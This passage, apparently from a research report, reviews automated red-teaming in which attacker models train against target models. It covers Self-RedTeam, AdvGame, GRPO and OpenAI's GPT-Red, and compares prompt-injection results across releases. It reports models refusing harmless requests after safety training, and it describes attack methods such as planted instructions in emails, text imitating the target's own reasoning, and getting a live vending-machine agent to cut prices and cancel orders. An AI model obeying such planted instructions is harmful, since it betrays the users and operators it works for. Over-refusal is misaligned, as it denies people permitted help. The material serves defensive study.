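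The training also differs from the theorem because Liu and colleagues add rewards that are not part of the zero-sum game, such as one for following a set format. They argue that the proof still holds because these rewards can be treated as limits on the strategies each player may use. However, one of these limits forbids the target from refusing harmless requests, and the proof relies on a target that refuses everything. A target that refuses only harmful requests could probably replace it, but the proof would need that extra step.

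### Why real rewards are not zero-sum

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a zero-sum reward makes the red model's task too easy. If the red model wins whenever the target does badly, it can win by making the target produce gibberish, which is neither a useful answer nor a safe refusal. Training would then teach the target to avoid gibberish instead of harm.

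The two sides' interests differ even more when the target is an agent with a job to do. In the earlier example of an agent summarising emails, one of which contains a planted instruction, a developer might score the possible outcomes like this:

| Outcome | Red model | Target |
|---|---|---|
| The target obeys the planted instruction | 1 | −1 |
| The target ignores it and writes the summary | 0 | 1 |
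| The target ignores it but gives up on the summary | 0 | 0 |
| The attack breaks the rules, and the target writes the summary | 0 | 1 |

The game isn't zero-sum, because the second and fourth rows add up to 1 instead of 0. If the target gives up on the summary, it loses a point that the red model doesn't gain, so the red model isn't rewarded for making the target useless. As in GPT-Red, an attack that breaks the rules earns nothing.

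### How two learners can go round in circles

Suppose player A always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors and player B always plays scissors. B is losing, so B learns to play paper. A responds by learning scissors, B learns rock, A learns paper, B learns scissors and A learns rock. After these six changes, the players are back where they started. Each new move beat the opponent's current move, but neither player has become better at the game.

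A red-teaming loop could cycle in the same way. The target might learn to resist one trick but forget how to resist an earlier one, and the red model would then return to the earlier trick. The attack success rate would keep rising and falling, which could look like healthy competition.

Training against past opponents reduces this problem. Suppose that in ten games a player has met rock five times, paper three times and scissors twice. Against that record, paper would have won five games and lost two, so it is the best choice. If the record were evenly split, every choice would win as often as it lost, and switching would gain nothing. In a method called fictitious play, each player keeps choosing the best response to the other's whole record. In a two-player zero-sum game, their average choices then approach a Nash equilibrium. Training against several opponents at once has a similar effect,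 because a trick that beats only one of them earns less reward.

It isn't clear how often language models cycle like this. SEAS showed no sign of it over three rounds, since each new target resisted the older red models better than the previous target did.

### A growing set of opponents

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) keeps every earlier model as a possible opponent. The loop starts with one red model and one target. Each iteration trains a new red model against a mixture of the existing targets, and a new target against a mixture of the existing red models. It then measures how every red model does against every target and uses the results to set the mixtures for the next iteration.

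Suppose there are two models on each side, with these attack success rates:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red model 1 | 10% | 60% |
| Red model 2 | 70% | 20% |

The best mixture for the attacking side uses the two red models equally often, which gives a 40% success rate against either target. The best mixture for the defending side is 40% target 1 and 60% target 2, which holds either red model to a 40% success rate. The next red model therefore trains against targets drawn in those proportions. If it succeeds 55% of the time, the attackers have gained 15 percentage points. Exploitability is the sum of the most each side could gain in this way, and it is zero at an equilibrium.

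The red models and targets have separate weights, although all started from the same 3-billion-parameter chat model. In each conversation, a red model and a target exchange messages for several turns, and a model trained on human safety judgements scores each of the target's replies for toxicity. The red model's reward is the total toxicity score over the conversation, and the target's reward is the negative of that total, so this game is zero-sum. Each new red model also gets a bonus if its messages differ in meaning from those of earlier red models.

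Ma and colleagues report that training both the red model and the target gave stronger red models and safer targets than training only one of them. With a fixed target, one red model they describe asked about stealing in 54.7% of its prompts and about killing in another 23.1%.

They also argue that a varied set of models is necessary because red-teaming has the shape of a spinning top. In a game of this shape, the strongest strategies beat nearly all others, the weakest lose to nearly all others, and many in between form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Their evidence, which is how the spread of payoffs changed during training, is fairly indirect. Finding red models and targets whose results actually form a cycle would be more convincing.

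The method has two practical drawbacks. Every red model must be tested against every target, so ten models on each side make 100 pairs. The method also produces a mixture of targets, whereas a developer usually wants to release one model. In the example, the mixture limits both red models to a 40% success rate, but if the developer released only target 1, red model 2 would succeed 70% of the time.

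### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues use a single set of weights for both the red model and the target. Given a seed request and instructions, the model first rewrites the request as an attack. It then answers the rewritten request as the target. In each role it reasons before it writes, and this reasoning is hidden from the other role.

Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful and half are harmless. The red model tries to make harmless seeds look alarming so that the target refuses them. Including harmless seeds prevents the target from winning by refusing everything.

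A safety classifier decides whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The table shows the target's reward if each part of the score is worth one point.

| Request | Reply | Harm | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Gives a safe alternative | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Gives the harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
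| Harmless | Answers safely | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The red model gets the opposite total, plus a separate reward for keeping the seed's original intent, harmful or harmless. For harmful requests, a plain refusal scores higher than a safe alternative if the classifier doesn't count the alternative as a refusal. The theorem instead assumes that a refusal is worth less than a safe and useful reply.

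Liu and colleagues rescale each role's results separately before updating the shared weights, because the two roles have opposite rewards. They found this critical for learning both roles in one model. They also mix in ordinary question-and-answer training because self-play alone made the model worse at conversation.

The benefit of self-play was measured against another copy of the model trained only as a target. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-14B on four public tests. Both trained versions also received the ordinary question-and-answer training.

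| Test | Original | Trained only as a target | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, disguised requests | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| WildGuardTest, disguised requests | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak, disguised requests | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| DAN, role-play attacks | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

The model trained with self-play did better on three of the tests and about the same on the fourth. It refused slightly more disguised but harmless requests, answering 96.9% of them, compared with 98.8% for the model trained only as a target.

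The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of letting the red model learn. The target-only version seems to have trained on the original seeds, which are plain requests, while the self-play version trained on a mixture of plain and disguised ones. Some of the improvement could therefore come from training on disguised requests, whether or not the red model learned. A red model that rewrote the seeds but never learned would have been a better control.

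The benefit for the red model is clearer. When Liu and colleagues trained a red model against a fixed target, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. The effective number of tactics, which is how many equally common tactics would give the same diversity, was 1.9 with the fixed target and 4.6 with self-play. By the end of training against the fixed target, only about 60% of the red model's rewrites kept the original intent of their seeds.

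### Separate models with different goals

AdvGame, by Paulus and colleagues, gives the red model and the target separate weights. They argue that shared weights mix up the two roles' goals, and that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted can't be a safe target. A shared model might also learn to refuse to attack. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B as the target, they had to use a version with its refusals removed as the red model, because the ordinary version wouldn't write attacks.

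AdvGame also changes the red model's goal. The red model wins if the target complies when the seed is harmful, or if the target declines to answer and offers something related when the seed is harmless. The red model is therefore trained to make the target mistake one kind of request for the other, and it gets no reward for gibberish.

Like the judge in *Rainbow Teaming*, AdvGame's judge compares replies instead of scoring them. In each training step, the red model writes two versions of a seed, and the target gives two replies to each. The judge picks the better reply to each version, and the target learns from both pairs of replies through DPO. The judge then compares the two winning replies to decide which version was the stronger attack, and the red model learns from the pair of versions, also through DPO. Because this comparison uses the target's better reply to each version, a single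 chance failure by the target is less likely to count. A version that changes the seed's meaning automatically loses.

The models that generate the attacks and replies use a running average of their recent weights. This is a little like training against past opponents, because neither model can adapt only to the other's latest change.

Paulus and colleagues tested each part of the method on Qwen2.5-7B. In the fixed version, the red model learned to write in the right format but not to attack better.

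| Attack success rate | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame with a fixed red model | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame with separate scores instead of comparisons | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| AdvGame without averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the red model halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak and lowered it by about a third on DAN, but made almost no difference on HarmBench. The other two features mattered more. Even with a fixed red model, AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam, so most of its lead can't come from training the two models together.

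Attack programs that adapt to the target also succeeded less often after training. PAIR, which has a language model revise an attack after each failure, succeeded 7.2% of the time, down from 45.0% against the original model. The success rate of GCG's token search fell from 61.6% to 25.3%.

Paulus and colleagues say that the training slightly decreased compliance with harmless requests. This is fair for Qwen, whose compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless requests fell from 100% to 94.4%. But Llama's compliance fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, so it refused almost a third of them. Llama improved on XSTest, from 84.4% to 88.0%, which suggests that the problem was mainly with harmless requests written to look like attacks.

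### Comparing attempts within a group

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, train both models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In this form of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt is judged against the others. The training signal for an attempt is

(its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

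Suppose the red model writes four attacks with the same aim, which score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.35. The first attack gets a signal of about 1.7, so training makes it more likely. The other three get about −0.6 each, so they become less likely. If all four had scored 0.1, every signal would be zero and the red model would learn nothing from the group.

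If neither model has practiced before joint training begins, the target quickly learns to resist the red model's weak attacks, and most attacks then get the same low score. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore train the red model against a fixed target first. The two models, which have separate weights, then take turns, each learning for ten steps while the other stays fixed.

A judge based on GPT-4.1 rewards the red model when the target's replies are harmful and match the goal, and when the red model's prompts are coherent and keep to the goal. The target's reward is 1 minus the harm score on harmful requests, and a helpfulness score on harmless ones. The researchers rescale each of the red model's scores within the group before adding them. Otherwise, if the harm scores ranged from 0 to 0.02 and the prompt scores from 0.2 to 0.8, the prompt scores would almost entirely determine the red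 model's reward.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the target and a red model twice its size, the attack success rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, from 85.9% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak and from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN. With a red model of the target's own size, the rate fell only to 8.1% on HarmBench and 31.7% on WildJailbreak. Starting with an untrained red model also raised the average success rate on all four safety tests, although the results varied a lot between runs. A strong red model therefore seems to improve the defence. But the main experiments don't include a target trained against a fixed red model, so they don't show how much the red model's continued learning adds.

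Bullwinkel and colleagues also report that their targets answer more of XSTest's harmless requests than targets trained with Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, but this comparison is unreliable. They took the other methods' results from Paulus and colleagues, who measured compliance differently. The original Qwen model scores 95.6% in one set of measurements and 82.4% in the other. Each method changed XSTest compliance by at most two percentage points from its own starting point.

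The red model's attacks narrowed to a few ways of framing a request, even though the target was changing. Two methods for keeping its choice of words random didn't fix this. In contrast, Liu and colleagues had found that self-play kept the attacks varied. One possible reason for the difference is that the GRPO red model had already trained against a fixed target, so its attacks may have been narrow before joint training began.

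### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red combines the two ideas, because its red model trains against many targets and the targets learn too. Its red model and targets have separate weights. Wallace and colleagues describe an iteration in seven steps:

1. Draw a training task, made up of a conversation, some files and one of the targets.
2. Choose a place for the attack and a goal, such as getting the target to send a password to an outside address. The red model also receives some background, such as the user's last message.
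3. Let the red model try out attacks on the target and submit one. The trial runs are then discarded.
4. Check that the submitted attack follows the rules, and give it a reward of 0 if it doesn't.
5. Put the attack in its place and let the target carry on from there.
6. Score both sides, typically by whether the attack worked and whether the target completed the user's task.
7. Update the red model and the target by reinforcement learning.

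The third step makes GPT-Red different from a red model that writes a single prompt and receives a score. GPT-Red has a limited number of trial queries. After each one, it can see the judges' feedback, sometimes everything the target did, and often the target's token probabilities. It can then edit the attack and try again, or write a program that produces many variations. In one test, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities.

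Wallace and colleagues measured the value of these trials using a red model with no special training. With the same number of queries, it broke the target in more test cases when it could learn from each failure than when it made independent attempts, and the gap grew with the number of queries. An outside attacker would usually see less of what the target was doing, so the trials probably give the red model an advantage many real attackers lack.

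GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and trained against OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5. Its training matched some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs in scale, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published run of its kind for safety. The academic experiments are far smaller, with each Self-RedTeam run taking two to four hours on four graphics processors.

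Once GPT-Red had finished training in this contest, OpenAI used it to write attacks for the training of GPT-5.6, the released model. To continue the contest, a new red model would have to train against GPT-5.6.

### What GPT-Red's experiments compare

Most of the comparisons come from smaller runs, in which a red model with no refusal training attacked a smaller GPT-5 model. The tasks were direct prompt injections, in which a user's message tries to override higher-priority instructions.

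**Self-play compared with frozen attackers.** Wallace and colleagues trained targets against three kinds of red model: a frozen model that followed a prompt, a frozen model that could also make trial queries, and a model that learned through self-play. The self-play target improved fastest on held-out tests and ended up the most robust. This is better evidence for self-play than Self-RedTeam's comparison, because all three targets faced attacks written by a model. However, both frozen models were prompted rather than trained to attack, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of facing a skilled attacker from the benefit of facing one that keeps adapting.

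The researchers saved copies of both models during training and tested them against each other. Later red models attacked nearly every version of the target more successfully than earlier ones did. If the models had been cycling through the same attacks and defenses, some late red models should have done badly against early targets. During training, the red model's success rate dipped each time the target learned to resist an attack, then recovered as the red model found a new one. Simple attempts to override instructions appeared early, and more elaborate attacks, such as text that imitates the target's own reasoning, came later.

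In preliminary runs with only one target, the red model often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks, even though the target was also learning. As in the GRPO experiments, training the target wasn't enough to keep the attacks varied. Wallace and colleagues got more variety by adding targets, especially ones that were robust to different kinds of attack.

In an early run, the red model trained against nine targets with frozen weights. When the researchers tried the attacks that had worked on each target against the other eight, many did not transfer well. This suggests that the red model used its trial queries to find each target's particular weaknesses. If one attack had worked on all nine, training would have done little to push the red model toward others. Training against several fixed targets can therefore produce varied attacks if the targets have different weaknesses. But a red model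 with only one effective attack per target could produce the same result, so the result doesn't show that it found most of any target's weaknesses.

When Wallace and colleagues trained the red model without updating the target, it became good mainly at beating that target and did worse on others. It was also more likely to collapse onto a few strategies. This agrees with the results from Self-RedTeam and Active Attacks, but Wallace and colleagues give no data for their comparison, so the size of the difference is unknown.

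Together, these experiments are good evidence for using several targets and reasonable evidence for letting them learn. They don't show which matters more, because none of them compares several frozen targets with several learning ones.

### Keeping the red model safe

The loop leaves its developers with a safer target and a capable attacker. In a copy of a public prompt injection contest, GPT-Red found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also successfully attacked a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel a customer's order.

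Training a red model produces a better attacker than only removing a model's refusals. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested several models with their safety training removed, and most were poor at attacking GPT-4.1. One of them, a Llama model, succeeded on about 14% of HarmBench's requests. Their best trained red model, which could use up to five turns, succeeded on 91%. It also succeeded 82% to 93% of the time against three models it had never trained against. A leaked red model could therefore also threaten other developers' systems.

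In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI says that its red-teaming models are internal-only and that it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys. This is meant to make the released models more robust without giving malicious users access to the attacking skills. The announcement doesn't cover who has access to GPT-Red or how OpenAI protects its weights.

Paulus and colleagues similarly recommend that developers treat AdvGame's red model as a resource for evaluation, and use its weights, attack prompts and training records in controlled settings for authorised testing. The stored attacks need protection because they can still work on older models after the newest one is fixed, and some people still use those older models. When OpenAI replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on earlier GPT-5 models, some of those models were nearly twice as vulnerable.

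Neither arrangement is possible when the red model and the target share weights. Anyone who has the finished Self-RedTeam target also has its red model, and may be able to get it to write attacks with the right instructions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse the attacks against less secure models, but argue that finding weaknesses is a necessary step towards fixing them.

Keeping one red model private also doesn't prevent others from training their own. The code for AdvGame is public, and each run took at most 48 hours on 16 GPUs.

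## How to tell whether the loop made the target safer

If the attack success rate inside a loop falls from 40% to 20%, the target may have become harder to attack, the red model may have become worse at attacking, or the judge may be missing more of the harmful replies. The rate alone doesn't show which of these happened, and more than one can happen at once.

### Testing old and new versions against each other

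A developer who saves both models after every round can run every red model against every target. The table gives invented results for two loops. In both, the reported attack success rate would have fallen from 40% in round 1 to 20% in round 3.

| Attack success rate | Loop A, round 1 target | Loop A, round 3 target | Loop B, round 1 target | Loop B, round 3 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red model from round 1 | 40% | 10% | 40% | 39% |
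| Red model from round 3 | 65% | 20% | 21% | 20% |

In loop A, the old red model's success rate fell from 40% against the old target to 10% against the new one, so the target improved. The red model improved too, from 40% to 65% against the old target. In loop B, the old red model does almost as well against the new target as against the old one, so retraining barely improved the target. The reported rate fell because the red model got worse, perhaps by narrowing to a few mediocre attacks.

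All the attacks in such a grid come from one series of red models, and the target may only have learned to recognise patterns in their attacks. It therefore helps to test the red model on unfamiliar tasks too. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red ten data-theft tasks that it hadn't trained on, against a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5, prompted to do the same job, performed similarly on the easy tasks but stopped making progress on the harder ones, while GPT-Red continued to advance. If a red model does well on a test like this but badly against the newest target, the target has probably become harder to attack.

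The grid can't show whether the judge is lenient, because the same judge scores every cell. If the loop retrains its judge, the developer can re-score the round 1 replies with the latest version. Even a judge that never changes may make different errors as the target's style changes, as MART's human ratings suggested, so people need to read replies from both the first and the last target, ideally without knowing which target wrote them.

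A real improvement may also have causes other than the loop. The best control is a second copy of the target that starts from the same weights and gets the same training, except for the red model's attacks. Wallace and colleagues' smaller runs, in which they compared different red models, come fairly close to this. OpenAI changes many other things from one release to the next, so their comparisons between released GPT models lack such a control.

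### How far a test lies from training

The table ranks five tests by how much they differ from the target's training. Each also needs a check for over-refusal.

| Test | What is new to the target | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks from the same red model | The wording | Any kind of attack this red model doesn't write |
| Held-out kinds of attack | The trick | Weaknesses that appear only with other tools or tasks |
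| Held-out domains, such as coding after training on email | The tasks and tools | Tricks that the red model never found |
| Attacks written by people | The attacker | Attacks that people would write after studying this target |
| Attackers who adapt to the finished target | The attacker, who also learns from this target's replies | Attacks that need more time, skill or access than the test allows |

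The order is only a rough guide, because the target may resist a familiar trick in a new domain more easily than a new trick in a familiar domain.

Results can differ greatly between domains. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a published report on the model's tests, also includes results for Claude Mythos 5. Without extra safeguards, prompt injections against Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding, 0.82% in tasks that used a graphical desktop, and 29.7% in a web browser. An automated attacker ran the coding and desktop tests, while the browser test used attacks from professional red-teamers, so the domain may not be the only reason for the gap. Still, a developer who tested only coding would have missed the model's weakness in a browser.

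The number of attacks in the test also matters. If none of 300 attacks succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be about 1%, because at that rate all 300 would fail about 5% of the time. By the same calculation, if there are no successes in 30 attacks, the true rate could be nearly 10%.

The biggest difference between safety tests is whether the attacks are fixed or adapt to the target. Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences which withstand a fixed set of attacks can fail against stronger attacks adapted to them.

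Replayed attacks also tend to overstate how much newer models have improved. Researchers usually keep an attack because it worked on an earlier model, so the earlier model starts at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this for a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused more of them than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 did, but red models had written the prompts to beat earlier GPT models. To make the test harder for Astra, OpenAI took half of the prompts from a red model that had supplied none of Astra's training data.

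An attacker described as adaptive may have adapted to a model other than the one being tested. For its coding test, Anthropic used Shade, an attack program from the security company Gray Swan. Shade had optimised its attacks on the test's 40 scenarios against earlier models before Anthropic ran it on Opus 5 in the same scenarios. This is a harder test than a fixed list of old attacks, but a Shade attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might have done better.

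### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then tested it in most of these ways. For one test, Wallace and colleagues tried each GPT-Red attack several times on a target model and ranked the attacks by how often they worked. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each broad area of use, such as web search, and kept all of agentic coding out of the attack training.

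On these held-out sets, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks. The model had never seen any of these attacks, so this shows that training on weak attacks carried over to stronger ones and to new tasks. But on at least one set, nearly half of the attacks may still have worked. The true failure rate is probably a little lower, because some test cases are ambiguous or wrongly graded.

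Splitting attacks by strength can leave the same trick in both the training and test sets. If GPT-Red wrote a clumsy and a polished version of the same attack, the clumsy one could go into training and the polished one into the test. The results on held-out datasets and coding are therefore better evidence that the robustness is general.

The largest improvement was on attacks that imitate the target's reasoning, so that the target mistakes the attacker's instruction for its own idea. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 had a lot of robustness training, but none on attacks from strong automated red-teamers. The comparison also includes every other change across several releases. The test attacks came from a red model that specialised in this trick, and GPT-Red uses many variations of the same trick. The result is good evidence that the loop can fix a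 weakness it has found, but it provides little evidence about weaknesses the loop hasn't found.

OpenAI also recreated a public contest run by Gray Swan, in which people tried to get AI agents to obey planted instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, describe the original contest. In OpenAI's version, GPT-Red attacked each model from GPT-5.3 onwards. It succeeded less often against each new release, and in fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6.

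This comes closest to a test with an adaptive attacker, because GPT-Red could try out drafts on GPT-5.6 and revise them within a session. GPT-5.6 also ran without the extra safeguards of a released product, which made it easier to attack. However, it had trained on attacks from this same red model, with the same weights, and had learned to resist its usual attacks. A new red model trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

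When OpenAI replayed the human attacks from the 2025 contest against GPT-5.6, none had a confirmed success. The attackers couldn't adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6's responses, and all the attacks arrived through function calls, which are requests an agent makes to other software. The result shows that GPT-5.6 resists those particular attacks, but the same people might succeed if they attacked it today.

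GPT-5.6's failure rate therefore depends heavily on the test. It was 0.05% on GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, according to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, and almost half on the hardest held-out set. OpenAI built the attacker, the target and most of the tests, so it decided which attacks counted as valid and what counted as held out. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) points out that independent testing is still needed to find out how well the results apply elsewhere.

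### GPT-Red against human red-teamers

GPT-Red's success in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, also comes from OpenAI's copy of the contest. Wallace and colleagues replaced the human-written attack in each scenario with one written by GPT-Red. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

This advantage seems to have come partly from GPT-Red's training and partly from being able to test attacks on the target. GPT-5.5, which wasn't trained as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still.

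Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not always better than human red-teamers, because people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. The contest couldn't measure this ability because its scenarios and goals were set in advance. In a real deployment, a person might notice that an agent reads calendar invitations and that nobody has thought to check them. The comparison supports using GPT-Red to search known scenarios thoroughly, but not dropping human testers.

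### What a 3.8% success rate means over many attempts

TechRepublic reports that indirect injections had an average success rate of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* warns that at that rate, many attacks would get through if an attacker tried hundreds or thousands of times.

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.962ⁿ, or about 54% for 20 attempts and 98% for 100. Measured rates over many attempts are usually lower, as the table shows.

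| Target and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, graphical desktop | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 1 of 14 scenarios |

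The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others from the Opus 5 system card.

The measured rates are lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that in 10 scenarios out of 100, each attempt has a 38% chance of success, while in the other 90, no attempt works. The average is still 3.8%. After 20 attempts per scenario, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in all ten weak scenarios and in none of the others, so the success rate will be 10% instead of 54%. Something like this happened in the desktop test of Opus 5, where all of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts were in a single scenario.

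If attempts within each scenario are independent, the formula gives the highest result for a given average, because any variation between scenarios lowers it. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than one who makes independent attempts, as seen in GPT-Red's trial queries. The 54% is therefore a rough guide rather than an upper limit.

A developer should report both the attack success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios with at least one successful attack. A low rate per attempt can hide a scenario in which the target fails regularly, and an attacker who finds that scenario has no reason to try the others.

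Neither figure is the probability that an attacker will break into a real system. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually know less about the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. However, a single planted web page can reach many agents. If 10,000 agents read the page and each had a 3.8% chance of obeying the instruction on it, about 380 would be expected to obey.

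### Results on Gray Swan's newer benchmark

Gray Swan has since built a benchmark with 28 new scenarios, in partnership with several AI developers and the UK and US government institutes. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks that people had written for these scenarios and that worked on many models. It tested its own models without extra safeguards, but it tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

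GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly any better than GPT-5.5 on this benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. This suggests that the further gains OpenAI measured between these two releases carried over poorly to attacks written by people. It doesn't show that the loop has no effect, because GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. Anthropic is a competitor, and its Opus 5 had the lowest rate, 2.0%, but Gray Swan and the government institutes also contributed to the benchmark.

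The two companies' tests also rank the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders.

| Attack success rate | OpenAI's indirect tests, per attempt | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna is the most robust of the three models on OpenAI's tests and the least robust on Gray Swan's, so a developer looking for the most robust model would choose differently depending on which tests they used. The results may differ because all three models learned to resist GPT-Red's kind of attack, while the more capable Sol is better at recognising unfamiliar ones. The difference in the number of attempts could also contribute, since the rates rise at different speeds for different models.

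### Newer models

OpenAI continued training on attacks from an automated red-teamer with its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. On OpenAI's own indirect tests, the share of attempts the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one eighteenth of its previous level. If attempts were independent, an attacker would still have a 4% chance of at least one success in 20 tries and a 19% chance in 100.

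Gray Swan also tested Astra, using 1,810 attacks from its contests in early 2026. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra thus resisted human-written attacks substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas GPT-5.6 had not improved substantially on GPT-5.5. But the reduction was about threefold rather than eighteenfold, and Astra had its safeguards switched on, so some of the gain may come from those rather than the model's training. Anthropic used a different set of attacks, so Astra's 8.5% can't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0%.

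OpenAI also tested Astra with attackers that converse with the target and change their strategy along the way. These attackers were held out of training and were quite different from the training attackers. The target passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attacks, so the test gets harder as *n* grows. Astra did better than earlier models. This test is probably better designed than the replica of the contest, which used GPT-Red itself as the attacker, although OpenAI again supplied the attackers.

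Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. It also warns that, in at least some cases, the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions only the improvement.

Results for Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also depended on the test. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), it largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On the Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly because of failures in graphical computer use. An adaptive attacker is usually a harder test than a fixed set of attacks, but a well-chosen set written by people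 can expose weaknesses that the adaptive attacker misses.

A contest with live attackers would avoid some of the problems with replayed attacks. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan began one in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Models in Gray Swan's public contests have their safeguards on, so the results will reflect those safeguards as well as the models' training.

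Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more expertise than fooling chatbots did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. If the attack success rate falls from one contest to the next, the models could therefore be stronger, or fewer skilled people could have taken part. Including an older model in each contest would help distinguish these explanations, because attacks on that model should succeed about as often as before if the attackers are equally skilled.
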